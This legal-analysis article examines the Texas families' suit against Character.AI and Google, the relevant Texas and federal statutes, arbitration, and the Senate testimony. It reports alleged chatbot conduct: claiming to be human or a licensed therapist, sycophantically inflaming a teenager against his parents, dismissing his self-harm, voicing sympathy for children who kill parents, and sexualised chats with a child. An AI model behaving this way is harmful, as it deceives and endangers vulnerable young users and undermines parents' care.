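# The Texas families' lawsuit against Character.AI and the Texas Attorney General's investigations

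## Character.AI, the first lawsuit, and who can enforce Texas law

On 9 December 2024, two Texas families sued Character Technologies, Inc., the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas. They alleged that the app's chatbots had harmed their children. On 12 December, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced an investigation of Character.AI and fourteen other companies.

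The families wanted a court to hold Character.AI liable for injuries. Paxton's office enforces consumer and privacy statutes, several of which don't allow injured families to sue for damages. Both proceedings followed a Florida lawsuit over the same app.

### Character.AI and Google

Users of Character.AI exchange messages with "Characters", chatbots that play a fictional person, a celebrity, an interviewer or a therapist. A large language model (a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce replies word by word) writes each Character's replies. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in the Florida case, describes the app in detail. Its facts come from the plaintiff's complaint, which the judge had to take as true at that stage. The screen looks like an ordinary messaging app. An ellipsis appears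 before each reply, as if someone were typing, and the replies contain stutters and noises such as "Uhm". The complaint alleged that many Characters say they are real people when a user asks.

Users can also create a Character by entering a name, a description and a definition, and can share it or keep it private. According to the complaint, the company's programming and training data still shape most of what such a Character writes, which makes it harder to blame the user for the text. The app is free, with a $9.99 monthly subscription for faster replies and exclusive content. Until August 2024, it was rated suitable for children aged twelve and over.

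Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company in November 2021. As engineers at Google, they had developed LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. In May 2023 the company turned to Google for cloud computing, and Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. On 2 August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google took a non-exclusive licence to Character's language model and rehired both founders, along with several key employees.

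These ties explain why Google is a defendant in lawsuits over an app that it did not sell. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida relied less on the most conspicuous tie, the 2024 deal, than on earlier ones. Garcia, the plaintiff there, alleged that the underlying model was invented and first built at Google, and that the app could not have run without Google's processors. The court found this enough to treat Google as the possible maker of a defective component. She also alleged that Google's own researchers had documented the dangers of such models, which supported a claim that Google knowingly helped a wrongdoer. Google answered that it was only an investor and a supplier of services.

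Character.AI closed its chatbots to users under eighteen in November 2025. In October 2026, it filed for bankruptcy and agreed to sell some of its assets to Disney for $20 million.

### The Florida suit

The same two organisations supported the plaintiffs in the Florida and Texas cases. The Social Media Victims Law Center is a Seattle law firm that Matthew Bergman founded in 2021 to sue social media companies on behalf of families. The Tech Justice Law Project is a smaller legal organisation. Its founder and director, Meetali Jain, was co-counsel in the Florida case, according to the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that publicly backed the case.

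In October 2024, about seven weeks before the Texas filing, they sued in Florida for Megan Garcia, whose fourteen-year-old son had died by suicide that February after about ten months on the app. Her main claim was strict product liability, meaning liability for harm from a defective product without proof that the maker was careless. Under this theory, the company would be liable for how it built the app, much as a carmaker is liable for bad brakes. A suit over the chatbot's words alone would have faced earlier decisions in which courts refused to treat ideas and expressions as products, including one that rejected a claim that a video game had inspired a stabbing. Garcia's other claims included negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and deceptive trade practices, according to Tech Policy Press's tracker of technology lawsuits.

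The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that Character.AI was a service and that its output was speech users have a constitutional right to receive. In an order filed on 21 May 2025, she let almost all of the claims proceed. She held that Character.AI is a product insofar as a claim arises from defects in the app, but not insofar as it arises from ideas or expressions within the app. The alleged design defects she listed were the app's failure to confirm users' ages, its lack of a reporting mechanism, its human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. The distinction between design and expression is harder to apply than to state because the boy encountered a conversation, but Conway reasoned that the harmful exchanges were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

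The judge did not decide whether the chatbot's output is speech. The company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but in her view it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. It had relied on comparisons with video games and social media without explaining how they were similar. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. That seems a little harsh, since the order spends about eight pages on the subject.

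Garcia's side also read the order generously. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), her lawyers praised Conway for reaching the core issue of whether the language model is a defective product. Conway decided more narrowly that Garcia had alleged enough under Florida law to continue. She dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress because the conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida precedent and was not directed at Garcia herself. The founders could argue again, after 90 days, that a Florida court had no power over them. The order did not bind any judge in Texas, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial.

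One of Garcia's surviving claims, under Florida's deceptive-practices statute, has a close Texas counterpart. She alleged that the company passed off its Characters as real people, some of them licensed therapists. Conway let the claim proceed because the complaint alleged that the boy believed the Characters were real, though she noted that it never specifically alleged that he thought the therapist Characters were licensed. A private plaintiff has to connect the deception to a person it hurt, but the Texas Attorney General can sue over the same conduct without doing so.

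### The four statutes

Three Texas laws and one federal law bear on what a company like Character Technologies may do with young users.

| Statute | In effect since | Who may sue | Penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA) | 1973 | Attorney General; consumers | State: injunction and up to $10,000 per violation. Consumers: economic damages, and more if the violation was knowing |
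| Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act (SCOPE Act) | 1 September 2024 | Attorney General; parents of an affected minor | State: the DTPA's remedies. Parents: a declaration or an injunction |
| Texas Data Privacy and Security Act (TDPSA) | 1 July 2024 | Attorney General only | Injunction and up to $7,500 per violation, after a 30-day chance to cure |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA, federal) | April 2000 | Federal Trade Commission; state attorneys general | Commission: up to $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate. States: injunction, damages or restitution for residents |

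The DTPA is the broadest. It bans "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in trade and gives a list of examples, which lawyers call the laundry list. *Texas*, a law-book chapter on the statute, explains that the Attorney General's Consumer Protection Division can sue under the general ban or the list. Consumers can sue too, but the private claim fits a case like this one badly. The statute defines a consumer as someone who seeks or acquires goods or services by purchase or lease, and a child using the free version of an app does not easily fit that definition. The act also excludes most claims for bodily injury or death.

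The SCOPE Act was written specifically for children online. *Use of Digital Services by Minors* (2023), its text in the Texas Business and Commerce Code, requires a service to have every new user register an age. Its main duties apply to a "known minor", meaning someone who registered as under eighteen or whose parent has told the company that they are. The company must collect no more personal data from these users than the service needs. It may not share or sell that data, track their precise location, show them targeted advertising or let them make purchases, unless a parent whose identity it has verified changes those terms. It must give such parents tools to control the account's settings and to monitor and limit their child's time on the service. It must also have a strategy for keeping known minors away from material that promotes, among other things, suicide, self-harm, eating disorders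 or sexual exploitation.

The statute bars private suits except by the parent or guardian of a known minor affected by a violation. That parent or guardian can seek a declaratory judgment (a ruling on who is in the right) or an injunction, but cannot bring the case as a class action, and the statute does not provide for damages. A family whose child has already been harmed could use the act to make a company change its practices, but would need other legal claims to seek compensation.

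It is debatable whether the act covers Character.AI. Apart from a separate age-verification rule for sites with a large share of sexual material, the act applies only to services that let users interact socially with other users, create a profile, and post content that others can see. Sharing a custom Character looks like posting content, but it isn't clear that talking to one counts as interacting with another user. The act also exempts small businesses as the federal Small Business Administration defines them, and the TDPSA has a similar exemption.

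The two remaining laws, the TDPSA and COPPA, govern data. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Garcia (2025) described a chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". The TDPSA gives Texans the right to see, correct and delete the data a company holds on them, and requires consent before a company processes sensitive data. Data from a known child under thirteen counts as sensitive, and the company must handle it as COPPA prescribes. COPPA requires services that are directed at children under thirteen, or that have actual knowledge that a user is that young, to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting personal information. Neither law's special protections for children cover a seventeen-year-old, such as the older of the two children in the Texas suit.

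Families cannot sue under COPPA or the TDPSA. COPPA provides no private claim, and the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *No Private Right of Action* (2023) rules one out under the TDPSA. Before suing under the TDPSA, the Attorney General must give the company at least 30 days' written notice of the provisions he thinks it has broken. He may not sue over a violation if, within that time, the company fixes it and confirms this in writing, with supporting documents and a promise not to repeat it. This provision has no expiry date, so a company that responds promptly to a first notice can avoid any penalty.

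### The SCOPE Act in court

The SCOPE Act's duty to shield minors from harmful material is the provision closest to what the Texas families alleged, but Texas has never been allowed to enforce it. Two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and NetChoice, sued in July 2024. On 30 August, two days before the act took effect, a federal district court in Texas blocked the monitoring and filtering requirement. The court found that the requirement was too broad and too vague under the First Amendment and that it conflicted with Section 230, the 1996 federal law that keeps online services from being treated as the publisher of what other people post.

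A student group, two individuals and an advertising agency brought a second challenge. On 7 February 2025 the same district court blocked three more provisions: the ban on targeted advertising to minors, the duty to keep advertisers from offering minors unlawful products, and the age-verification rule for sites with a large share of sexual material. Age registration, the limits on collecting and sharing minors' data, and the parental tools stayed in force. Only the filtering requirement had been blocked when Paxton announced his investigation in December 2024.

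Texas appealed both orders. In July 2026, Judge Douglas (2026), writing for a divided panel in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, kept the first injunction and set aside the second. She held that Section 230 barred the filtering requirement because it would make companies monitor and remove other people's content. She also held that the second group of plaintiffs had not shown standing to challenge the filtering and advertising rules, and that a 2025 Supreme Court decision defeated their case against age verification. Judge James Ho dissented in part, arguing that Section 230 does not apply because choosing what to show a child is the company's own speech. Texas took up that argument in its request for a rehearing, according to MLex's *Texas asks US appeals court to revisit challenge to SCOPE Act* (2026).

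On 28 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit granted the request in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026), vacating the panel's opinion and sending the case to the full court. No date has been set for argument. The order does not mention the district court's two injunctions, but because the panel's opinion was vacated, both presumably stand, including the one the panel had set aside.

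The outcome may settle less for Character.AI than for social media, because the Section 230 dispute is about posts that users write, while a Character's reply comes from the company's own model. If the full court agrees with Douglas, Texas could still argue that the filtering duty applies to chatbot output. It would then have to overcome the district court's First Amendment objections, which the panel did not address.

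## What the two Texas families alleged and asked for

Matthew Bergman and Meetali Jain signed the families' 126-page filing, the *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas’ Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024). A.F. sued on behalf of her son, J.F., and A.R. sued on behalf of her daughter, B.R. The court papers identify them by their initials. About twenty pages describe J.F., and little more than one page describes B.R. Most of the rest covers Character.AI's history, Google's part in it and tests the lawyers ran on the app.

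The complaint's cover page has the wrong case number, 6:24-cv-01903, which belongs to Megan Garcia's Florida suit. The court's stamp on each page has the right one, 2:24-cv-01014. The families also asked for wrongful-death damages although both children were alive, a request that also seems to have been left over from the Florida complaint. No court ruled on whether the families' factual claims were true. Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026, according to Law360.

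### J.F.

J.F. lived with his parents and siblings in Upshur County, Texas. The complaint describes him as "a typical kid with high functioning autism" who helped around the house and adored his little brother. He had begun to struggle at school shortly before the pandemic, and his parents switched him to homeschooling, which he loved. They didn't allow social media, and they set Apple's parental controls to block any app rated above 12+.

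Character.AI got past that filter because Apple's store rated it 12+ until July 2024 (or possibly August, according to one paragraph of the complaint), when the rating rose to 17+. J.F. downloaded it in about April 2023, when he was 15, without telling his parents. A.F. nonetheless alleged that she had relied on the rating "in allowing J.F. to download it". Both statements can be true if she relied on the rating by setting the filter, but a defence lawyer would have asked about it. She mentioned the 12+ rating again in later testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). Even after Apple's change, Protect Young Eyes, which reviews apps for parents, found the app rated 17+ at Apple but "Teen" on Google Play.

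According to his family, within months J.F. almost stopped talking, hid in his room, lost twenty pounds and had panic attacks when he tried to leave the house. In the autumn of 2023 he asked to go back to public school, but his parents thought he was too aggressive to be safe around others. They limited him to two hours of free screen time a day, and when they tried to cut back further he flew into rages. A psychologist and other therapists could not explain what was wrong.

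In September 2023 A.F. took his phone to look for an answer, and he pushed her. She took it again in late October, and he punched, kicked and bit her. Around 4 November she searched it while he slept and found a message in which he urged a younger sibling to download Character.AI, which led her to his chats. She also found photographs of injuries he had inflicted on himself, and he told her the app had taught him how.

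J.F. was 15 or 16 during the chats that his mother, A.F., found that November, although the complaint's introduction and most news stories describe the chatbots as talking to a 17-year-old, which was his age when she sued. The Washington Post's *An AI companion suggested he kill his parents* (2024) reported that, as the lawyers were preparing the filing, J.F. tried to hurt himself while his younger siblings were present, and that A.F. took him first to an emergency room and then into inpatient care.

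### What the chatbots wrote

In many of the messages in the complaint, J.F. voices an ordinary teenage grievance and a Character replies with a stronger version of it. When he wrote that his parents "tend to be overprotective to a degree", a Character replied that they were "way too protective". When his mother forgot to buy him a pencil sharpener, another attributed it to a "pattern of ignoring and neglect". Others told him that they adored him. One cited Bible passages to argue that Christians are sexist and hypocritical, and J.F., who used to go to church every week, stopped going.

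The exchanges about self-harm are more serious. According to the complaint, a Character called Shonie told J.F., who had not raised the subject, that it hurt itself when it was sad. A different Character blamed his parents for his injuries. When J.F. said he planned to show his parents the injuries so that they could help him, a Character replied that they didn't "sound like the type of people to care", and he answered, "You're right."

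One Character responded better, asking him to promise not to hurt himself again and to "call a hotline or something" first. The lawyers included this exchange and argued that it showed the app was haphazard, since a user's safety depended on which Character he was talking to. The exchange also makes it harder to argue, as they do elsewhere, that harmful replies are inherent in the product.

J.F. also talked to a Character that presented itself as a psychologist. Popular Science's *AI chatbot suggested a teen kill his parents, lawsuit claims* reports that it told him "it's almost as if your entire childhood has been robbed from you", then asked whether he felt it was too late to get those experiences back. The complaint includes a single screenshot of this exchange, under a heading about practising psychotherapy without a licence, and does not say whether J.F. thought he was talking to a real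 psychologist.

The message that made the case famous was a Character's reply to J.F., who had evidently complained about phone hours, because the reply begins by repeating them. In the text Popular Science reproduced, the Character then brings up news stories in which a child kills his parents after a decade of "physical and emotional abuse". It says that things like this make it "understand a little bit why it happens", and ends, "I just have no hope for your parents."

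The reply groups a limit on phone use with ten years of abuse and expresses sympathy for children who kill, but it does not tell J.F. to do anything. It is an alarming message to send to an angry teenager, but the lawyers overstated it. Their heading reads "C.AI Encouraged J.F. To Murder His Parents". Their introduction says the app told him that murder was a reasonable response to screen limits, while a later paragraph says only that it "might be" one. Center for Humane Technology's press release, *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals How Character.AI’s Inherently Dangerous Product Designs Harm Children* (2024), uses "justified" instead of "reasonable".

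Reporters used different verbs for what the chatbot allegedly said about killing parents. Bloomberg Government's *Autistic Teen's Family Says AI Bots Promoted Self-Harm, Murder* (2024) says it "suggested he could kill his parents". The headline of Michigan Public's *Lawsuit*, an NPR story, uses "hinted", which seems closest to the text. More than a year later, Fortune (2026) still wrote that the chatbot had allegedly called murder a reasonable way to retaliate.

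The hours are also inconsistent. The Character's message describes a "6 hour window" between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., which is five hours, and the complaint gives the limit as two hours. J.F. may have exaggerated or the rules may have changed, but the lawyers did not explain the difference.

There is stronger evidence of encouragement in the messages from a Character modelled on the singer Billie Eilish. It called J.F. a "spoiled kid" for not standing up to his parents and told him to "just do something about it", without saying what. Another Character told him that his parents did not deserve to have children. The lawyers put these messages from separate Characters side by side, but J.F. had read all of them.

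### B.R.

B.R. was nine and in third grade when a sixth-grader showed her the app at a youth group that her own mother had organised. She downloaded it to her own device, "presumably registering as a user older than she was", as the complaint concedes. A.R. found out in October 2024, when B.R. was about eleven. A.R. alleged that the app had consistently exposed her daughter to "hypersexualized interactions", causing her to develop sexualised behaviour too early.

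The complaint quotes none of B.R.'s chats and names no Character that she talked to. It says she used Character.AI for almost two years, but only "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff thinks this is true but cannot yet show it. That seems a little too long, since the lawyers say elsewhere that the mobile app launched around May 2023. If the case had gone to trial, B.R.'s part would have depended almost entirely on records held by the company.

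### The causal argument

The families' complaint begins with the training data to explain why a program would turn J.F. against his parents when nobody had told it to. The lawyers alleged that the model learned from text that included toxic conversations and sexually explicit material. They argued that the replies J.F. received resemble the outrage common on internet forums because the model had learned from such forums.

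The lawyers alleged that Character Technologies tuned its model for long conversations, which keep users on the app and yield more training data. A model tuned to please users tends to agree with them, which researchers call sycophancy. If a user is angry at his parents, the model tends to express anger at them too. The lawyers argued that the app's human mannerisms and declarations of love then made J.F. trust what he read, and that adolescents are especially susceptible because the parts of the brain that govern impulse and judgement are still developing.

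The exchange about overprotective parents fits this account because the chatbot's reply goes further than J.F. had. So does the time people spend on the app. The Washington Post cited an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that the average user spent 93 minutes a day on it in September 2024, 18 minutes more than the average for TikTok. But people may spend that long on the app simply because they enjoy it, and the complaint cites no internal document showing how Character Technologies tuned its model.

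The lawyers also had to show that the words were the company's own and not those of the users who create Characters. They tested this by giving Characters instructions. One that was told never to kiss anyone kissed the tester within a few exchanges, and another that was told never to swear listed swear words on request. In a fresh chat, the second Character gave them less readily but still gave some. The tests support the claim that users don't control the Characters they create. They also helped the lawyers argue that Character.AI supplies its own content, which would take it outside Section 230's protection for what other people post.

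In August 2024, a tester posing as a 13-year-old asked a "Mental Health Helper" whether it was a real doctor, and it replied that it was a real person and not a bot. In November 2024, a "Psychotherapist" claimed fourteen years of experience and offered therapy to a user in Texas. Testers working for the plaintiffs wrote these prompts at least nine months after A.F. found her son's chats. The results show what the app could produce in late 2024, but they are only indirect evidence of what it did to J.F. the year before.

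The largest gap was in the chat record. A.F. had only what she could find and capture on her son's phone, and the lawyers said the complaint's examples were "just a fraction" of that. The company held the rest of the data. More chats may have been on J.F.'s iPad, which his parents had locked in a safe, but he had changed the passcode and said he would destroy the device if they returned it. The app also lets users rewrite a chatbot's replies. In the Florida case, Character Technologies said the boy had written some of the most explicit messages himself, according to Fox Business' *AI chatbot encouraged teen to kill his parents, lawsuit claims*. The app labels rewritten replies as edited, Michigan Public reported, and the Texas lawyers said nobody had edited any of the chats they cited.

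Even a full record would not have settled whether the app caused J.F.'s decline. The complaint relies heavily on the fact that he got worse after he started using it. A.F. told The Washington Post that the dates of particular chats matched changes in his behaviour. For example, his relationship with his brother got worse after a chatbot told him that his parents loved his siblings more. This is better evidence than the order of events alone, though it comes from a parent who was searching for an explanation. The newspaper also reported that J.F. had social and emotional difficulties that made it hard to find friends. A lonely, unhappy boy might well talk to chatbots more as he gets worse, and the chatbots might then make him worse still. The families did not have to prove that the app was the only cause, but they would have needed experts to separate its effect from that of other causes.

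### The ten counts

The complaint makes ten legal claims, or counts, based on these facts. The defendants are Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company Alphabet.

| Type of claim | Counts | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | I: defective design; II: failure to warn | I: Character Technologies and Google; II: all defendants |
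| Negligence | V: negligence per se; VI: defective design; VII: failure to warn | V: Character Technologies; VI and VII: all defendants |
| Helping a wrongdoer | IV: aiding and abetting | Google |
| Emotional harm | VIII: intentional infliction of emotional distress | All defendants |
| Children's data | III: COPPA; IX: unjust enrichment | III: Character Technologies; IX: all defendants |
| Deception | X: DTPA | All defendants |

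The product claims are central, as they were in Florida. The lawyers listed designs they considered safer: an adults-only app, a compulsory subscription as a rough age check, parental controls, and chatbots that don't say "I" or pretend to be typing. The negligence claims overlap with these but require proof that the company was careless. Under negligence per se, breaking a law meant to protect people automatically counts as carelessness. Early in the complaint, the lawyers said they would apply this theory to sexual solicitation, unlicensed therapy and inciting J.F. to violence. But the negligence per se claim, Count V, covers only sexual abuse and solicitation, and it refers to "such statutes and regulations" without naming any.

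The families use the message about killing parents, which made the headlines, as evidence that the product was dangerous. The complaint has no separate count for it and doesn't include it among the dangers listed under defective design, although that list includes chatbots that encourage suicide.

The lawyers based the DTPA count on two alleged deceptions. Characters claim to be human, which contradicts the app's disclaimer, and Characters called "Psychologist" or "Therapist" advertise expertise in recognised treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. The lawyers alleged that the company had never tested whether these Characters performed like a licensed therapist, had employed no therapists to check, and held no Texas licence to provide counselling. They compared this with the Federal Trade Commission's September 2024 case against DoNotPay, a company that sold an AI legal service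 without testing it against a human lawyer. In August 2025, Paxton opened an investigation into the same kind of Character.

The count under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act has weak points. One of the three deceptive practices the lawyers quoted from the statute, making false claims about where goods come from, has nothing to do with the case. They also tied the deception to the sale of subscriptions but did not say that either child had bought one, although the act lets only consumers sue. They claimed damages for the cost of therapy, medical care and disrupted schooling, and asked the court to triple them.

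The two data claims treat the children's conversations as something the company took. The families argued that subscriptions could never have paid for the app. They put running costs at $30 million a month and paying subscribers at about 139,000, so each subscriber would have had to pay around $215 a month instead of $9.99. They argued that the real value lay in what users typed, which trained the model that Google licensed as part of a $2.7 billion deal. Under unjust enrichment, a court can make a defendant give up a benefit that it would be unfair to keep. The lawyers did not say how much of the $2.7 billion two children's chats could account for, but it was probably very little.

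The COPPA count could help only B.R., since J.F. was already over twelve. It alleges that the company collected B.R.'s data without notifying her mother or getting her mother's consent. COPPA gives families no right to sue, and the lawyers did not explain how they could bring the claim anyway. They would also have had to address the false age B.R. presumably gave. By the time Character Technologies released a separate model for teenagers, users had to be 13 to sign up, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. The 12+ rating helps the family because it suggests that the company was willing to let children younger than its own minimum find the app.

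None of the ten counts relies on the SCOPE Act or the TDPSA. Families cannot sue under the TDPSA, and both laws took effect after J.F.'s mother had found his chats. B.R. was apparently still using the app when the SCOPE Act took effect, so A.R. might have been able to get an injunction under it, though not damages. But the act's main duties cover only known minors, and B.R. had probably registered as someone older.

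### What they wanted

The families asked for punitive damages and for damages covering pain and suffering, medical care, lost enjoyment of life and financial losses, but did not specify an amount. The parents also cancelled, on their children's behalf, any user agreement the children had accepted, which is relevant to whether the company could send the case to private arbitration.

The families' most drastic request was for an order taking Character.AI offline until the defendants could show they had fixed its defects. The Florida suit had included no such request, and Jain told Popular Science that the difference was that both Texas children were alive and still in danger. To support this, the complaint cites J.F.'s statement that he would use the app again the first chance he got. The order was apparently meant to cover adults too unless the company could reliably tell who was a minor,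 but the sentence on this point is garbled.

The lawyers proposed a series of increasingly strict measures for the children's data that stopped short of a shutdown. The company would first tell the court how it had collected minors' data and which models it had trained with it. It would then label that data, limit its use, and either filter out self-harm content or withdraw models that kept producing it. The strictest measure was algorithmic disgorgement, an order to delete models built with improperly obtained data.

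It was unclear which model disgorgement would require the companies to delete. According to the complaint, Character Technologies had stopped building its own models after the Google deal and was adapting open ones such as Meta's Llama. The model trained on J.F.'s chats would then mainly be the one Google had licensed, which the families' lawyers believed Google would build into its Gemini chatbot. Google told Fox Business that it had not used Character.AI's models or technologies in its products. If that was true, deletion might have changed little for users of either app, though it would have taken away something the companies had paid for.

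### The companies' first replies

Character Technologies declined to discuss the lawsuit. A spokesperson, Chelsea Harrison, told The Washington Post that the company wanted the app to be "both engaging and safe" and was building a model for teenagers. Google's spokesperson, José Castañeda, called the two firms "completely separate, unrelated companies" and said that Google had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model. That does not really address the complaint's allegation that the founders developed the underlying technology while they worked at Google. Shazeer and De Freitas did not respond to NPR's requests for comment, Michigan Public reported.

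On 12 December, three days after the filing and the day Paxton announced his first investigation, Character Technologies described its changes in more detail. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reported that the teen model would steer away from sensitive or suggestive replies, and that some mentions of suicide or self-harm would bring up a notice with a crisis line. The company was also working on parental controls and a reminder that would appear after an hour's use, which teenagers would eventually be unable to dismiss. It had developed the teen model over the previous month, so the work began after Garcia sued but before the Texas families did.

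Interim chief executive Dominic Perella told Axios that models in this business should be "fun to talk to". Some of the changes directly addressed the complaint, since J.F. had received no automatic crisis notice and his parents had had no controls within the app. But in later tests for *AI Companions Decoded*, Common Sense Media found that users could easily get round Character.AI's guardrails for teenagers.

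## The case in court: arbitration, testimony and settlement

For much of 2025, the families and Character Technologies argued over whether the two children had given up their right to go to court when they signed up for Character.AI. The two sides settled before any court decided whether the app had harmed J.F. or B.R.

The company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, also asked the court to dismiss them from the case, according to MLex's *Character.AI co-founders seek dismissal from chatbot child safety litigation in Texas*. In Florida they had argued that the court lacked jurisdiction over them, and they may well have argued the same in Texas, since both live in California. The families' lawyers had prepared for this argument by alleging that the founders designed the app intending to promote it to Texans.

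### What the children agreed to

On 10 March 2025, Character Technologies asked the court to send the families' claims to arbitration, where a private arbitrator would decide them instead of a judge and jury. The motion, which A.F. later gave the Senate as an exhibit to *Testimony of A.F* (2025), describes how each child signed up. J.F. opened his account on 1 July 2023 and had to tick a box accepting the terms of service. B.R. opened hers on 19 August 2024 without having to tick a box, but a notice beside the sign-up button stated that creating an account meant accepting the terms. According to the company, J.F. gave a false name and hid his email address, and B.R. gave no name at all.

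These dates don't match the complaint, which alleges that J.F. downloaded the app in about April 2023 and that B.R. had used it for almost two years before October 2024. The company launched its mobile app on 23 May 2023, so J.F. could not have downloaded it in April. The families' lawyers confirmed that these were the accounts at issue, though the company's lawyers acknowledged that the children might have used the service before signing up or had other accounts. A July start would still roughly fit the decline that J.F.'s family described. The difference matters more for B.R., whose account was only about two months old when her mother found out about it.

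Every version of Character.AI's terms since the public launch has contained an arbitration clause. It covers "any and all disputes or claims that have arisen or may arise" between the user and the company, except small claims, so it would also cover events before sign-up. Users also give up jury trials and class actions. They can still complain to federal, state or local agencies, which may seek relief on their behalf where the law allows. The clause could therefore keep the families out of court, but it did not stop the Texas Attorney General from acting on the same facts.

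### Who decides whether a child can cancel

Minors can usually cancel their contracts, a right called disaffirmance. The complaint cancelled "any and all" agreements on behalf of J.F. and B.R. while both were under eighteen. The parents added that they had never accepted the terms themselves and that any agreement with their children was unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce.

The company's lawyers replied that an arbitrator, not the judge, had to consider these arguments. They argued that a minor's contract is valid until the minor cancels it, so J.F. and B.R. had each made a valid contract by signing up. They also argued that it made no difference that the parents had brought the lawsuit, because they were suing on their children's behalf.

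The lawyers then relied on the delegation clause in the terms, which leaves "all issues" to the arbitrator, including whether the arbitration agreement is enforceable. Under *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson*, a 2010 Supreme Court decision, courts enforce a delegation clause unless the other side challenges that clause specifically. A.F. and A.R. had cancelled their children's agreements as a whole, so on this view they had not specifically challenged the delegation clause.

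The company had good authority for this result, though it sounds circular to make a child go to arbitration to establish that he didn't have to go. Two federal appeals courts, the Sixth and Seventh Circuits, had left disputes over minors' contracts to arbitrators. The lawyers cited no such decision from the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, but that court had held in 2002 that an arbitrator should decide whether someone lacked the mental capacity to make a contract.

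Character.AI's lawyers had a second argument in case the judge did consider disaffirmance. They argued that a minor cannot keep the benefits of a contract while rejecting its obligations, and pointed out that someone had opened B.R.'s account on 31 December 2024, three weeks after the lawsuit began, though they did not say who. Against J.F., they cited the complaint's statement that he would return to the app the first chance he got as evidence that he wanted to keep his contract. That inference seems weak. The families' lawyers had included the statement to show why a court should take the app offline, and in the Facebook case on which the company's lawyers relied most heavily, the minors had actually gone on using the site after they sued.

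In April 2025, Magistrate Judge Roy Payne granted requests from Character.AI, its founders and Google to send the claims to arbitration. MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025) describes a brief order that refers only to "reasons orally assigned". The order therefore doesn't show which arguments persuaded him, and it offers little guidance to other judges.

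The families had opposed the motion in March, but A.F. later wrote that they submitted to arbitration because fighting it would have taken longer. Defeating the motion could have delayed them more than losing, because the company could have appealed immediately and, under *Coinbase v. Bielski*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision, Payne would have had to pause the case during the appeal.

### A.F. at the Senate

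On 16 September 2025, A.F. testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee as "Jane Doe". She said that J.F. was living in a residential treatment centre under constant monitoring, according to the hearing record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). She accused the company of trying to silence her by forcing the case into arbitration and then refusing to take part. She also said it had made J.F. answer lawyers' questions under oath in a deposition while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of the people treating him.

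A.F. was more specific in her later written answers, which the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) published. She wrote that the company delayed paying the arbitrator's fees and that its lawyers asked J.F. "no more than ten minutes' worth of questions". She may have meant the late fees when she described a refusal to take part, since the company did question J.F. She did not say what the lawyers asked, but questions about when J.F. signed up and whether he had used the app since would have been relevant to disaffirmance. If the lawyers needed only ten minutes, they could probably have got the answers in writing. Arbitration is usually confidential, so her account is hard to check.

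A.F. also told the senators that the company was relying on a contract that capped its liability at $100. She cited the company's motion, which discusses the arbitration clause but does not mention a cap. A later version of the terms does contain one. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability and $100 Cap*, a page from a service that monitors companies' terms, reproduces the wording as of May 2026. It limits the company's total liability to $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater, and excludes indirect and exemplary damages. The terms J.F. accepted in 2023 may have been worded differently. If a similar cap applied to him and he had paid nothing, he could have recovered at most $100 for everything the complaint alleged. Cancelling the contract would remove any such cap along with the arbitration clause.

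Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, said he had invited representatives of the companies but none had come. Character Technologies expressed sympathy for the families in a statement quoted in Axios' *Grieving parents press Congress to act on AI chatbots* (2025). The company said it had given senators information earlier in the year and looked forward to working with legislators.

### J.F. returns to court

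Two weeks after the hearing, one of the two families told the court that it had won a partial arbitral award, a ruling on some of the issues in an arbitration. The family asked the court to lift the stay, the order pausing the lawsuit, according to *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (Mealey's, 2025). *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family’s Chatbot Negligence Suit* (Mealey's, 2025), published on 21 October, reports that the magistrate judge lifted the stay for one child's claims.

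That child was J.F. A.F. told the Senate Judiciary Committee in written answers that the arbitrator had found the clause unenforceable against her son and that her case was back in court. But Mealey's describes the finding as a decision that the claims fell outside the arbitration provision. A.F.'s version fits the dispute over disaffirmance better.

B.R.'s claims apparently remained on hold. The company's argument about keeping the benefits of a contract was stronger against her because someone had used her account after the lawsuit began.

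A.F. complained that companies usually choose the arbitrator, although this one ruled against the company. Her complaint about delay is stronger. She wrote that the arbitration would leave the family still at the starting point ten months after filing. The Eastern District of Texas is known for moving quickly through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Without the arbitration, the families might already have had the company's records of the children's chats, which they needed to fill the largest gap in their case.

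### The end of open-ended chat for minors

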